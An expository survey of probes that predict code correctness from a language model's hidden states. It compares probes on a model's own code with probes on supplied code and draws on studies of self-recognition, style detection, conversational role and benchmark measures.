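# Reading correctness from a code model's hidden states: its own code and code written by others

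## The question and how a correctness probe works

Language models often write code that reads well but does the wrong thing. Running tests exposes many of these failures, but tests take time and often do not exist. Researchers have therefore looked for a quicker sign of correctness inside the model. As a model processes a program, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A small classifier trained on these numbers, called a probe, can often separate correct programs from incorrect ones without running them.

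HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, offers a simple case. The task HumanEval/121 asks for the sum of the odd values that sit at even positions in a list, where Python counts positions from 0. One language model answered with this loop (the listing shortens a variable name):

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += lst[i]
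    return total
```

The loop starts at position 1 and moves in steps of two, so it visits only the odd positions. The reference solution, the answer that ships with the benchmark, visits the even ones (again with variable names changed):

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum([value for position, value in enumerate(lst)
                if position % 2 == 0    # even position
                and value % 2 == 1])    # odd value
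```

For the list [7, 2, 5, 3], the reference solution returns 12 and the loop returns 3. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) shows that the open-weight model CodeLlama 7B gives the wrong loop a higher probability, but a score computed from hidden states ranks the reference solution first.

In that comparison, both programs were part of the model's input. A model can also write such a loop itself in reply to the task. Does a signal that flags the loop when the model wrote it also flag the loop when someone else did? Own code is code sampled from the same model whose hidden states the probe reads. Supplied code is code in the model's input written by a person, another model or an automatic editing tool. The difference matters in practice because labelled supplied code is easy to collect, while a tool that monitors a coding agent has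 to judge code the agent has just written.

### Hidden states and where to read them

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector. Each layer in turn then updates these vectors. For an input $x$, the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}(x)$ is the vector that the model computes at layer $l$ for token $i$. In models that generate text from left to right, this vector depends only on token $i$ and the tokens before it. The state at the word `range` in the faulty loop can therefore reflect the task description and the opening lines, but not the return statement.

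A 60-token program in a model with 32 layers yields about 2,000 hidden-state vectors, and anyone building a probe must choose which to use. One common choice is the last token's state, which can draw on the whole input. Another is the response average, the mean of the states over all the program's tokens.

Experiments by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in *The Geometry of Truth* support reading the hidden states near the end of a text. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its hidden states, one position and one layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the states at the city's name moved the answer towards "TRUE", as expected, but so did replacing those at the sentence's last word and full stop. This suggests that information about the whole sentence collects at its end.

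The wording around the program also matters. A neutral prompt contains only the task and the code. A concept prompt asks the model to consider the amount of some concept in a text and stops just before the answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced this template in *Representation Engineering*. For code, the prompt ends with "The amount of correctness in the code is", so the model's answer would come right after the last token. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues fitted their probe on neutral prompts and tested it on concept prompts.

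### Fitting a direction and scoring a program

Most of the probes in this literature are linear. They rest on one vector in hidden-state space, the correctness direction, along which correct programs score higher than incorrect ones. To find it, take $N$ tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect program, and write $h_n^+$ and $h_n^-$ for their hidden states at the chosen layer and position. The simplest method subtracts one class mean from the other:

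$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} h_n^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} h_n^-$$

The other method applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a cloud of points varies most. Here the points are the differences within pairs:

$$d_n = \varepsilon_n\,(h_n^+ - h_n^-), \qquad v_{\text{PCA}} = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_n \big(v \cdot (d_n - \bar d)\big)^2$$

The factor $\varepsilon_n$ is +1 or −1 and records which program came first in the subtraction, and $\bar d$ is the average difference. If every difference ran from incorrect to correct, $\bar d$ would equal $v_{\text{mean}}$ exactly, and subtracting it would remove what the pairs have in common. Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every second difference when they study behaviours such as honesty, so that the shared part remains as variation. PCA also does not determine which end of the axis means "correct",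 so a majority vote over labelled examples decides this.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues explain how each method can fail in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026). PCA keeps only the largest axis of variation, so if the programs in a pair differ more in length or formatting than in correctness, it can lose the correctness signal altogether. The mean difference keeps everything that differs systematically between the classes. The two programs for HumanEval/121 differ in the positions they visit, which is the fault, but they also differ in style. One is a loop with a running total and the other is a single expression, and they test for odd numbers differently. If these differences in style recur across the training pairs, the vector will include them along with the fault.

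Many studies use logistic regression instead. It fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. The result often classifies well, but $w$ need not point along the property of interest. Suppose that the model represents program length along a direction that overlaps with correctness. Logistic regression will tilt $w$ away from length to get a cleaner split of the training data. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, it arrives at $\Sigma^{-1}v_{\text{mean}}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states within the classes. That correction belongs to one dataset. When they test a mean-difference probe on a different dataset they leave the correction out, and the same caution applies to moving a probe from supplied code to own code.

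They also tested whether the model's output depends on these directions by fitting them on sentences about cities and adding them to the hidden states of false sentences about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means the model treats a false sentence as confidently true, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70B model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage may not hold at every size. Probes can also be non-linear, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares linear methods with a small neural network.

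Scoring a new program takes one forward pass through the model and a projection onto the direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

A higher score means the program lies further towards the correct side. The score has no natural zero, so on its own it can only rank programs. Judging whether a single program is correct requires a threshold, or the probability that logistic regression provides.

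Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they usually fit a direction at every layer on one set of tasks, choose the layer on a second set and report results on a third. Some also report the result from whichever layer did best on the third set. That result is an upper bound, because picking the layer this way requires test labels that a user would not have.

### Passing tests as the standard of correctness

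In these experiments, "correct" means that a program passes the tests that come with its task. Researchers assume that the reference solution is correct, and they call a model-written program that fails the tests a failed attempt. This standard is objective and easy to apply to many programs, but it is an approximation, because a faulty program can pass a handful of tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.8 tests per task, according to Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues. On the list [3, 3], for example, both programs for HumanEval/121 return 3, even though every line of the faulty loop runs. With too few tests, the loop would be labeled correct, and the probe would learn from a wrong label. The tests also don't measure speed or readability.

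Correctness also depends on the task. The faulty loop would be correct if the task asked for odd positions. A probe can therefore succeed only if the hidden states combine information about the request and the code, or if something else in the code happens to correlate with correctness in the data.

### Measures

Four measures recur in the studies, and their numbers are not interchangeable.

| Measure | What it compares | Result of guessing |
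|---|---|---|
| AUC | A randomly chosen correct program with a randomly chosen incorrect one, usually from any task; the measure is the chance that the correct one scores higher | 0.5 |
| Pairwise accuracy | A correct and an incorrect program for the same task | 50% |
| Selection accuracy | One correct program and three incorrect ones for the same task; the correct one must score highest | 25% |
| pass@rank-k | Several samples for one task, ordered by score; at least one of the first k must pass the tests | Depends on how many samples pass |

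AUC can overstate how well a probe detects correctness when it pools programs from different tasks. Suppose an easy task has nine correct programs and one incorrect, and a hard task has one correct and nine incorrect. A probe that responds only to task difficulty, and so gives every program for the same task the same score, reaches an AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half). Its pairwise accuracy is only 50%, because it cannot tell apart two programs for the same task. Such a probe can still help decide which tasks need a human reviewer, but it is useless for choosing among candidate programs for one task.

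For a set of tasks $P$, pass@rank-k is the share of tasks solved within the first $k$ places:

$$\text{pass@rank-}k = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{one of the top } k \text{ programs for } p \text{ passes}\big]$$

If every sample for a task fails, no ranking can select a passing one. A low value may therefore come from a weak code writer rather than a weak probe, so interpreting it requires the result of a random order and the share of tasks with at least one passing sample.

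### Where the method came from

Correctness probes grew out of work on true and false statements. In 2022 and 2023, Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Li and colleagues trained probes to classify truthfulness from hidden states. Burns and colleagues did it without labels, by searching for a direction that separates statements with opposite truth values. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that the probes may have learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark tested one candidate, how probable the text is. Probes they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so probability alone could not explain their truth probes. Zou and colleagues extended the approach to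 many concepts and called it representation engineering. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three LLaMA-2 chat models averaged 32.3% when the most probable answer was selected, and 57 to 61% when the answer was selected using a truthfulness direction. Zou and colleagues cautioned that reading a direction establishes only a correlation. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues applied this approach to code.

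### Three possible answers

The model may compute the same correctness signal no matter who wrote the code. If so, a direction fitted on supplied code would rank the model's own samples about as well as a direction fitted on its own code. Or the model may have two separate signals, in which case each probe would work on the kind of code it was fitted on and do no better than chance on the other.

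The remaining possibility is a shared signal mixed with cues about origin. If the training pairs set human reference solutions against failed attempts by models, the fitted direction is roughly

$$v \approx c + \lambda a$$

where $c$ is the shared correctness signal, $a$ separates human from model style, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the style cue. In a test on own code every program has the same author, so $a$ adds little except noise and the probe is left with whatever $c$ provides. In a test that sets working model code against faulty human code, $a$ pulls towards the wrong program and can push the AUC below 0.5.

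Similar reversals have been found with truth probes. Marks and Tegmark compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" with those of the form "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, the true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the two sets, while in LLaMA-2-70B they separated along a common direction. The answer for code may also differ between models. A drop in transfer (a probe's performance on a kind of code it was not fitted on) cannot settle the question alone, because either two separate signals or one mixed signal would produce it. Distinguishing these cases requires pairs of one correct and one incorrect program by the same author.

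## What differs between a model's own code and code it is given

Comparing a probe on a model's own code with a probe on supplied code only makes sense if the two kinds of code can produce different hidden states. A language model that writes from left to right computes the same states for a program it has just sampled and for a copy of that program pasted into the same place after the same prompt. A probe can therefore detect authorship only from the program's tokens, the text around the program, or the way researchers chose their examples.

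### Sampled and pasted copies give the same states

CodeLlama and LLaMA-2 are decoder-only transformers, as are most language models. Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for all the tokens in the input, including the prompt. At the bottom of the network, each token's vector depends only on the token and its position:

$$h_i^{(0)} = E(x_i, i)$$

Each layer's update then has two steps. Attention mixes in information from other positions, and a small network processes each position on its own. In its simplest form, the attention step computes

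$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j^{(l-1)}$$

where $V$ is a fixed matrix and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vectors at positions up to $i$. The sum stops at $i$, so later tokens contribute nothing. At layer 0, a state depends only on its own token. If every state at layer $l-1$ depends only on tokens up to its own position, then the same holds at layer $l$, because layer $l$ draws on nothing else. Repeating this step up through the network gives

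$$h_i^{(l)} = G_l(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

for some fixed function $G_l$.

To write the next token, the model turns the top state at position $i$ into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. That token is the only new input to the next step, which does not receive the token's probability or the rejected alternatives. Most software stores intermediate results for earlier positions to save time, but a fresh pass over the same tokens would produce the same values.

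Suppose a model writes the faulty loop for HumanEval/121, with `range(1, len(lst), 2)`. In a second session, someone gives the model the same prompt and inserts the same loop into its turn. At the closing bracket, both sessions have the same token sequence, so $G_l$ returns the same vector and any probe returns the same score.

In practice, two details can prevent a match. Computers round numbers and may add them in a different order when processing tokens one at a time than when processing a whole text at once, so the last digits can differ. The same characters can also form different tokens. A model might sample `ran` and `ge` separately, while the tokenizer turns a pasted `range` into a single token. Experimenters can avoid the second problem by saving the sampled tokens instead of the text.

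The argument also depends on nobody editing the hidden states during writing. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used two copies of the same model and added a different random vector to each copy's hidden states at every step of writing. They then passed the finished texts through the model and trained a small neural network on the resulting states to tell which vector had shaped each text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.1%. The vectors had changed the choice of words enough to be identified from the text.

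The identity above covers only left-to-right models. Diffusion language models start from a masked or noisy sequence and fill it in over several passes, and a position can usually draw on text to its right. The state at a token can change from pass to pass, so states recorded during writing may not match those computed from the finished program.

### How probable the code is under the model

One property of the tokens that varies with the author is how well the model predicts them. The surprisal of a program $x$ in context $c$ is $-\log_2 p(x \mid c)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it. Surprisal is measured in bits, and a probable program has a low value. If another author writes programs with probabilities $q(x \mid c)$, the average surprisal of that author's code under the model is

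$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[-\log_2 p(x)\big] = \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

with the context left out for brevity. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the author's code is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the author's habits depart from the model's, and it is zero only when they match. For code the model samples from its own probabilities, the average is simply $H(p)$.

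A model does not always assign higher probability to its own code than to code written by others. Suppose, for example, that a task has three possible solutions: a loop, a single expression and a recursive function.

| Author | Loop | Expression | Recursion | Entropy | KL divergence | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 bits | 0 | 1.5 bits |
| Person A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.5 bits | 0.25 bits | 1.75 bits |
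| Person B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Person B's choice of solutions differs more from the model's than person A's does, but B's code has the lowest surprisal of all because B always writes the solution the model rates most probable. The model behaves like person B at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. The surprisal of a model's own code therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

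In ordinary prose, too, how well a model's own text can be distinguished from human text depends on the circumstances. Ardoin and colleagues had four models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences and compared the results with human-written summaries using perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. With the article in the input, perplexity separated each model's summaries from the human ones with an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00. Without the article, the AUC for three models fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, which is close to chance. For Ministral-3-8B it fell to 0.32, which means that the human summaries were usually more predictable to the model than its own. They suggest that some of the human summaries may have been in its training data.

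A correctness probe can go wrong if one class of programs is more predictable than the other. In the HumanEval/121 pair, the program with the faulty loop was more probable. A probe that relied on surprisal would have to treat improbable code as correct to get that pair right, and it would then do badly on pairs where the bug is surprising.

### Preferring the fix but writing the bug

Probability scores can also conflict with what a model writes. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do*, studied 16,899 pairs of Java statements from open-source projects, each pair made up of a bug and its fix. They gave three small open models the code before the statement and compared the token probabilities of the two versions. They also sampled five continuations of the code each time and counted exact matches with the bug or the fix.

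The models favoured the fixed version over the buggy one in 68 to 79% of pairs when each version was scored by its least probable token. But when they wrote the line themselves, they reproduced the bug more often than the fix. This held whether the training data contained both versions, neither, or only one.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model can "know" that the fix should be more probable and still produce the bug when it samples. Some of this conflict may come from scoring each line by its least probable token, because the chance of writing a line is the product of all its token probabilities. In an invented example with two three-token lines, the bug's tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the fix's tokens all have 0.3. The fix scores higher on its least probable token, 0.3 to 0.1, but the products are 0.081 for the bug and 0.027 for the fix, so the model would write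 the bug three times as often.

The preference for the fix is much weaker when measured by perplexity, which takes every token into account. When the training data contained neither version, the models favoured the fix in 56 to 58% of pairs, and when it contained both, they favoured the fix in 49 to 53%. When it contained only the bug, StarCoder2-7B and SmolLM3 favoured the bug in 56% of pairs. Mellum-4B appears to be an exception, with 58% for the fix, but the paper also gives 47% for Mellum-4B by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean, so the two measures should agree on every pair, and the exception is therefore doubtful.

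A model could still write a mistake that a probe then detects in its hidden states, because information about the mistake may appear only after the model has made it. When the model writes the faulty loop, it has to choose the `1` in `range(1, len(lst), 2)` using the state just before it. A probe can read the state at the end of the line, which can draw on the starting point, the step size and the task description together. The same would be true of a pasted copy, so this explanation doesn't require the model to have any special knowledge of its own code.

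### Style

People and models also write code differently in ways that have little to do with correctness. In *CoDet-M4*, Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) collected about 500,000 Python, Java and C++ samples from people and five language models, and removed the comments. Their best classifier separated human from model code with an F1 score of 98.65%. Identifying whether a person or a particular one of the five models wrote the code was harder, at 66%. The classifier mostly confused CodeQwen1.5 with Nxcode, a fine-tuned version of CodeQwen1.5.

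Much simpler classifiers can find these differences too. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, 2026) used features such as program length, the number of imports and the presence of functions, along with two security scores. With these, it identified whether a person or a model wrote each of 528 samples with 93% accuracy, compared with 78% for always guessing "model". Part of this improvement may come from how Rashidi collected the code. The human samples were blocks taken from Stack Overflow answers, while the prompt asked the models for a complete solution, so differences in length are unsurprising.

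These classifiers perform much worse on unfamiliar code. In CoDet-M4, the best F1 score fell to 58% on short programs and code fragments from sources outside the training data. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 77 models and nine programming languages. The detectors' average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.63 on familiar languages and types of program, 0.42 on new languages, and 0.20 on new types of program in familiar languages. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test set as a whole.

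Style can still distort the results of correctness probes, even though style classifiers do poorly on new code. A probe is usually trained on one benchmark, where all the programs come from the same few sources, and this is where style classifiers do best. A probe that has learned one benchmark's style could score well there but fail on another benchmark, even if the author stays the same. That failure would look like a lack of transfer between the model's own code and supplied code unless the experiment also compared benchmarks with the author held fixed.

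Style distinguishes model code from human code better than it distinguishes one model's code from another's, so code from a different model is a useful intermediate case. If a probe works on another model's code but fails on human code, the failure is more likely due to human style than to the model having special access to its own work.

### Place in the conversation

Chat models use tokens to mark which parts of the input came from the user and which from the model, and these tokens affect every hidden state after them. Code the model wrote usually appears in the model's turn, and code it was given usually appears in the user's, but an experimenter can place either kind in either turn.

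| Who wrote the code | In the model's turn | In the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ordinary code generation | The model's sample, pasted back for review |
| Someone else | Code inserted as if the model had written it | Ordinary code review |

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared the two columns using identical text. The benchmark contains 2,047 problems with a wrong answer or a faulty step, most of them in mathematics. In one condition, the error was in the model's own turn and the model continued from there. In the other, the same error was in the user's message and the model began a new reply. Tsui calls the loss in accuracy the blind spot:

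$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position made no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovered from an error in its own turn. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without long reasoning first. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but usually did not without the added word.

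Tsui points to training data as a likely cause of the blind spot. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had a small or sometimes slightly negative blind spot.

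The test covers no code, and it measures whether a model goes on to reach the right answer, so it can't show how well a probe would detect the error. The 64.5% figure comes from errors that others had made and Tsui inserted. When he showed models their own mistakes in the user's turn, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest whether these appeared in the user's turn or their own.

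Tsui also compared hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each error, with the error placed in the model's turn and in the user's turn, and averaged the difference. Shifting the states along this direction, towards the user's turn, made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. A direction found on one set of mathematics problems also worked on the other two. Tsui calls it a conversational-role direction and does not claim that it represents authorship, because the role marker and the position in the conversation always changed together.

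Such a shift could affect a correctness probe in two ways. If moving a program into the model's turn adds the same vector $d$ to every state, the new score is

$$v \cdot (h + d) = v \cdot h + v \cdot d$$

If moving code from the user's turn to the model's turn changes every program's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC within the model's turn stay the same, but a threshold set on code in the user's turn would be wrong. If the position also changes how the model processes errors in the code, the ranking can change too. Reporting both AUC and accuracy at a fixed threshold helps tell these cases apart.

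Reasoning text matters for similar reasons. A model may write "positions start at 0, so I should check the range" before it writes a loop, and the hidden states at the loop can then reflect this doubt. If someone pastes only the loop into a new conversation, a probe may do worse on the same code because the reasoning is missing.

### Whether hidden states represent authorship

Tokens can contain signs of who wrote them without the model using those signs. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether the chat model could recognise its own prose. They showed it one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. It gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one in 52 to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset. The base model, which had not gone through chat training, did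 so in about 50% of cases.

Shown two texts side by side, the model could usually tell its own from a human's. It could often tell its own from another model's too, but much of this ability disappeared once Ackerman and Panickssery cut the texts to equal length. It may have been recognising the general style of chat models. Perplexity would have helped it identify its own text, but its choices had little relation to perplexity.

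They then subtracted the average hidden states for human text from those for the model's own text. Adding the resulting vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim authorship of any text, and subtracting it could make the model deny authorship. Removing the vector's component at layer 16 reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model's answers depend partly on this direction. The texts that scored highest along it were cheerful and conversational, and those that scored lowest were unpleasant or technically complex, so code could easily score as "not mine" just because it is technical.

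A probe can find much more than appears in the model's answers. Ardoin and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each news summary and fitted a linear classifier. It separated the models' summaries from human ones with an AUC of 0.99 or higher, even without the original article. But they did not include summaries by other models, so the classifier may have learned to detect machine writing in general.

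There is also a little evidence on code. In CoDet-M4, Orel and colleagues gave GPT-4o one example and asked it whether programs were written by a person or a model. It labelled 67% of its own programs as machine-written, compared with 38 to 56% of the other four models' programs. GPT-4o may partly recognise its own code, or its code may just look more typical of a machine. Its overall accuracy on human and model code was only 42%, and the test did not examine hidden states.

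In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues study whether models notice when someone has inserted text into their turn, because many safety tests insert text this way. In one version of their test, a model reviews a conversation and states whether it wrote all of its earlier turns. A model can notice inserted words that are unlike what it would have written. But if the words exactly match a sample from the model in the same context, the hidden states are identical too, so no such test can show the model telling them apart.

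The limit does not apply when an experimenter changes the hidden states directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added representations of known concepts to models' hidden states and found that the models could sometimes notice and name them. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report concepts injected this way. These experiments test whether a model can report on its own states. They do not show that ordinary sampling leaves a trace that pasting would not.

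### Which programs researchers choose

Even if a program's tokens and context are the same, the other programs in the dataset can differ. CoDet-M4 includes human solutions from programming contests only if they passed every test. Orel and colleagues removed irrelevant replies from the models' code but did not require the code to pass. This is reasonable for a study of authorship, but anyone who reused the data to study correctness would find that human authorship is correlated with correct code.

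The effect on a probe is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the share of correct programs that people wrote, and $b$ the share of incorrect programs that people wrote. A probe that detects human authorship perfectly and knows nothing about correctness would reach

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

if ties count as half. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the AUC is 0.80. If every correct program is human and every incorrect one comes from a model, it is 1.

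The kinds of bugs found in code also depend on who wrote it. The Java bugs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues studied had made it into a project and stayed there until someone fixed them, so obvious mistakes were probably rare. When a model writes a bug, it has given each faulty token enough probability to be sampled, and at temperature 0 each one was the most probable option. A probe that learns to detect low-probability tokens may therefore find many bugs in supplied code but miss the ones the model writes itself.

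## Probes on code the model writes itself

Researchers can read a model's hidden states before, while, or after it writes its own code. A state at the end of the prompt can hold information only about the task, while a later state can also reflect the program. Probes on these two kinds of state may measure different things even if their AUCs are similar.

### Before the model starts writing

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether a probe could predict from the prompt alone whether a model's program would pass. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, wrote one program for each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests. About 40% of the programs passed. Di Cicco took the hidden state at the last prompt token, compressed it with PCA and fitted a logistic regression. Over 50 random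 splits of the tasks into training and test sets, the probe's AUC averaged 0.881.

Prompt length accounts for some of this. A classifier that received only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657, and more flexible classifiers did no better. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 components of the hidden state and kept what was left over:

$$\tilde h_k = h_k - (\hat\alpha_k + \hat\beta_k\, n)$$

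Here $h_k$ is one component, $n$ is the number of prompt tokens, and the two fitted values describe the line. A probe on the adjusted states still reached 0.842.

Task difficulty is a bigger problem. The tasks vary in difficulty, and each has only one program, so the AUC always compares programs from different tasks. Suppose that a third of the tasks are easy, a third medium and a third hard, and that the model passes 80%, 30% and 10% of them. The overall pass rate would be 40%, as in Di Cicco's data. A probe that detected only a task's difficulty level would reach an AUC of 0.82.

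Other details of the experiment also suggest that the probe may be detecting task difficulty. After each failure, Di Cicco gave the model its code and the error output and let it try again, up to five attempts in total. The model solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had failed at first, so a first failure usually meant that the task was too hard for the model rather than that it had drawn an unlucky sample. Di Cicco also capped each response at 1,024 tokens, so a probe could predict some failures by detecting tasks that need long answers.

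A probe on the prompt also gives every program for a task the same score, because it reads the state before the model writes any of them. This experiment has no direct counterpart for supplied code, because the state just before a human solution placed after the prompt does not depend on whether that solution is right.

One way to rule out differences between tasks is to keep the task fixed and change its wording. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) did this in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* using CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether each program works and whether it has a particular security weakness. They replaced one character, three characters or a whole token in the prompt, and had CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B write code for each version at temperature 0. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder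 to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder.

They then trained a separate probe for each combination of model, programming language and weakness, again on the last prompt token. The AUC averaged about 0.70, but it varied with the weakness:

| What the probe predicted | Security depends on handling untrusted input | Security depends on one local choice, such as an algorithm |
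|---|---|---|
| The program works and is secure | 0.753 | 0.674 |
| The program works | 0.731 | 0.675 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model chooses the overall structure of a program, including whether to add a check, before it starts writing, but makes local choices only when it reaches them. They sorted the weaknesses into the two groups by hand, so this explanation needs an independent test. The held-out examples were also further edits to the same prompts. A probe could therefore have learned which damaged words lead to failure without detecting anything more general about security.

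### After the model has finished

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, developed the probe OPENIA. They had five open code models write ten programs for each task in the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP (500 short programming tasks) and DevEval (1,825 tasks set inside existing software projects). OPENIA passes the last layer's state at the last token of the response to a small neural network. When they trained it on 90% of a benchmark's tasks and tested it on the rest, its accuracy was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the model.

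Bui and colleagues also trained classifiers on the program text, encoded by two separate language models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+. These classifiers reached 0.64 to 0.75 on the same held-out tasks. They saw only the code, while the hidden states could also reflect the task description, so the advantage of hidden states may not come from special access to the model's own work.

OPENIA did worse on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) tried to improve this with AutoProbe, which reads several layers at the first and last tokens of both the response and the code, and learns how much weight to give each state. The table shows the accuracy of both probes on HumanEval after training on MBPP. The second column, calculated from the published counts, shows the accuracy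 of giving every program the more common label.

| Model that wrote the code | Most common label | OPENIA | AutoProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, both probes were less accurate than calling every program correct. The probes may still have ranked programs better than chance, because accuracy also depends on the threshold. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B passed 63% of the time on MBPP and 79% on HumanEval, so a threshold learned on MBPP may have been too strict for HumanEval.

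Prompt wording may also matter. Bui and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the two benchmarks' different prompt templates. In a preliminary test, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72. The same model wrote the code in both benchmarks, so a change of author cannot explain the drop.

On DevEval, AutoProbe's accuracy of 76 to 87% is about what it would get by calling every program incorrect, since 75 to 88% of the programs in that benchmark fail. Its security results are more informative. Vu and colleagues labelled programs using two automatic security checkers, and AutoProbe matched the label in 82 to 91% of cases, compared with 75 to 86% for the text classifiers.

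A probe's verdict on nearly identical code can also depend on which token's hidden state it reads. In one MBPP task, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder were asked to write code that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, and all three wrote code that checks for a sum instead. OPENIA caught the mistake in CodeLlama's answer but missed it in the other two, while AutoProbe caught all three. OPENIA read the last token of each answer, which was part of an English explanation after the code. That token was "correctly" for CodeLlama and "False" for the others. Pasted code often has no such explanation, so the last token of the code is a better position for comparing the model's own code with supplied code.

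In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) tested the newer models Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3.1 32B. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 1,055 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, which requires using common Python libraries. All ten programs for a task went into the same data split, so no test task appeared in training.

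Klassert saved the responses as text and later passed each one back through the model that wrote it to collect the hidden states. The replayed states are close to the originals but not identical, because the two software packages gave slightly different token probabilities.

For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUC depended on where Klassert read the last layer:

| Position | AUC across three types of probe |
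|---|---|
| First token of the response | 0.86 |
| First token of the code | 0.88 |
| Last token of the code | 0.90–0.91 |
| Last token of the response | 0.89–0.90 |

The probe at the first token of the response did almost as well as the one at the end of the code, which scored only about 0.04 higher. The hidden state at the first token can reflect the prompt and that token, but none of the program. Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern in Magicoder, where the F1 score at the last layer stayed between 0.74 and 0.78 across the same four positions.

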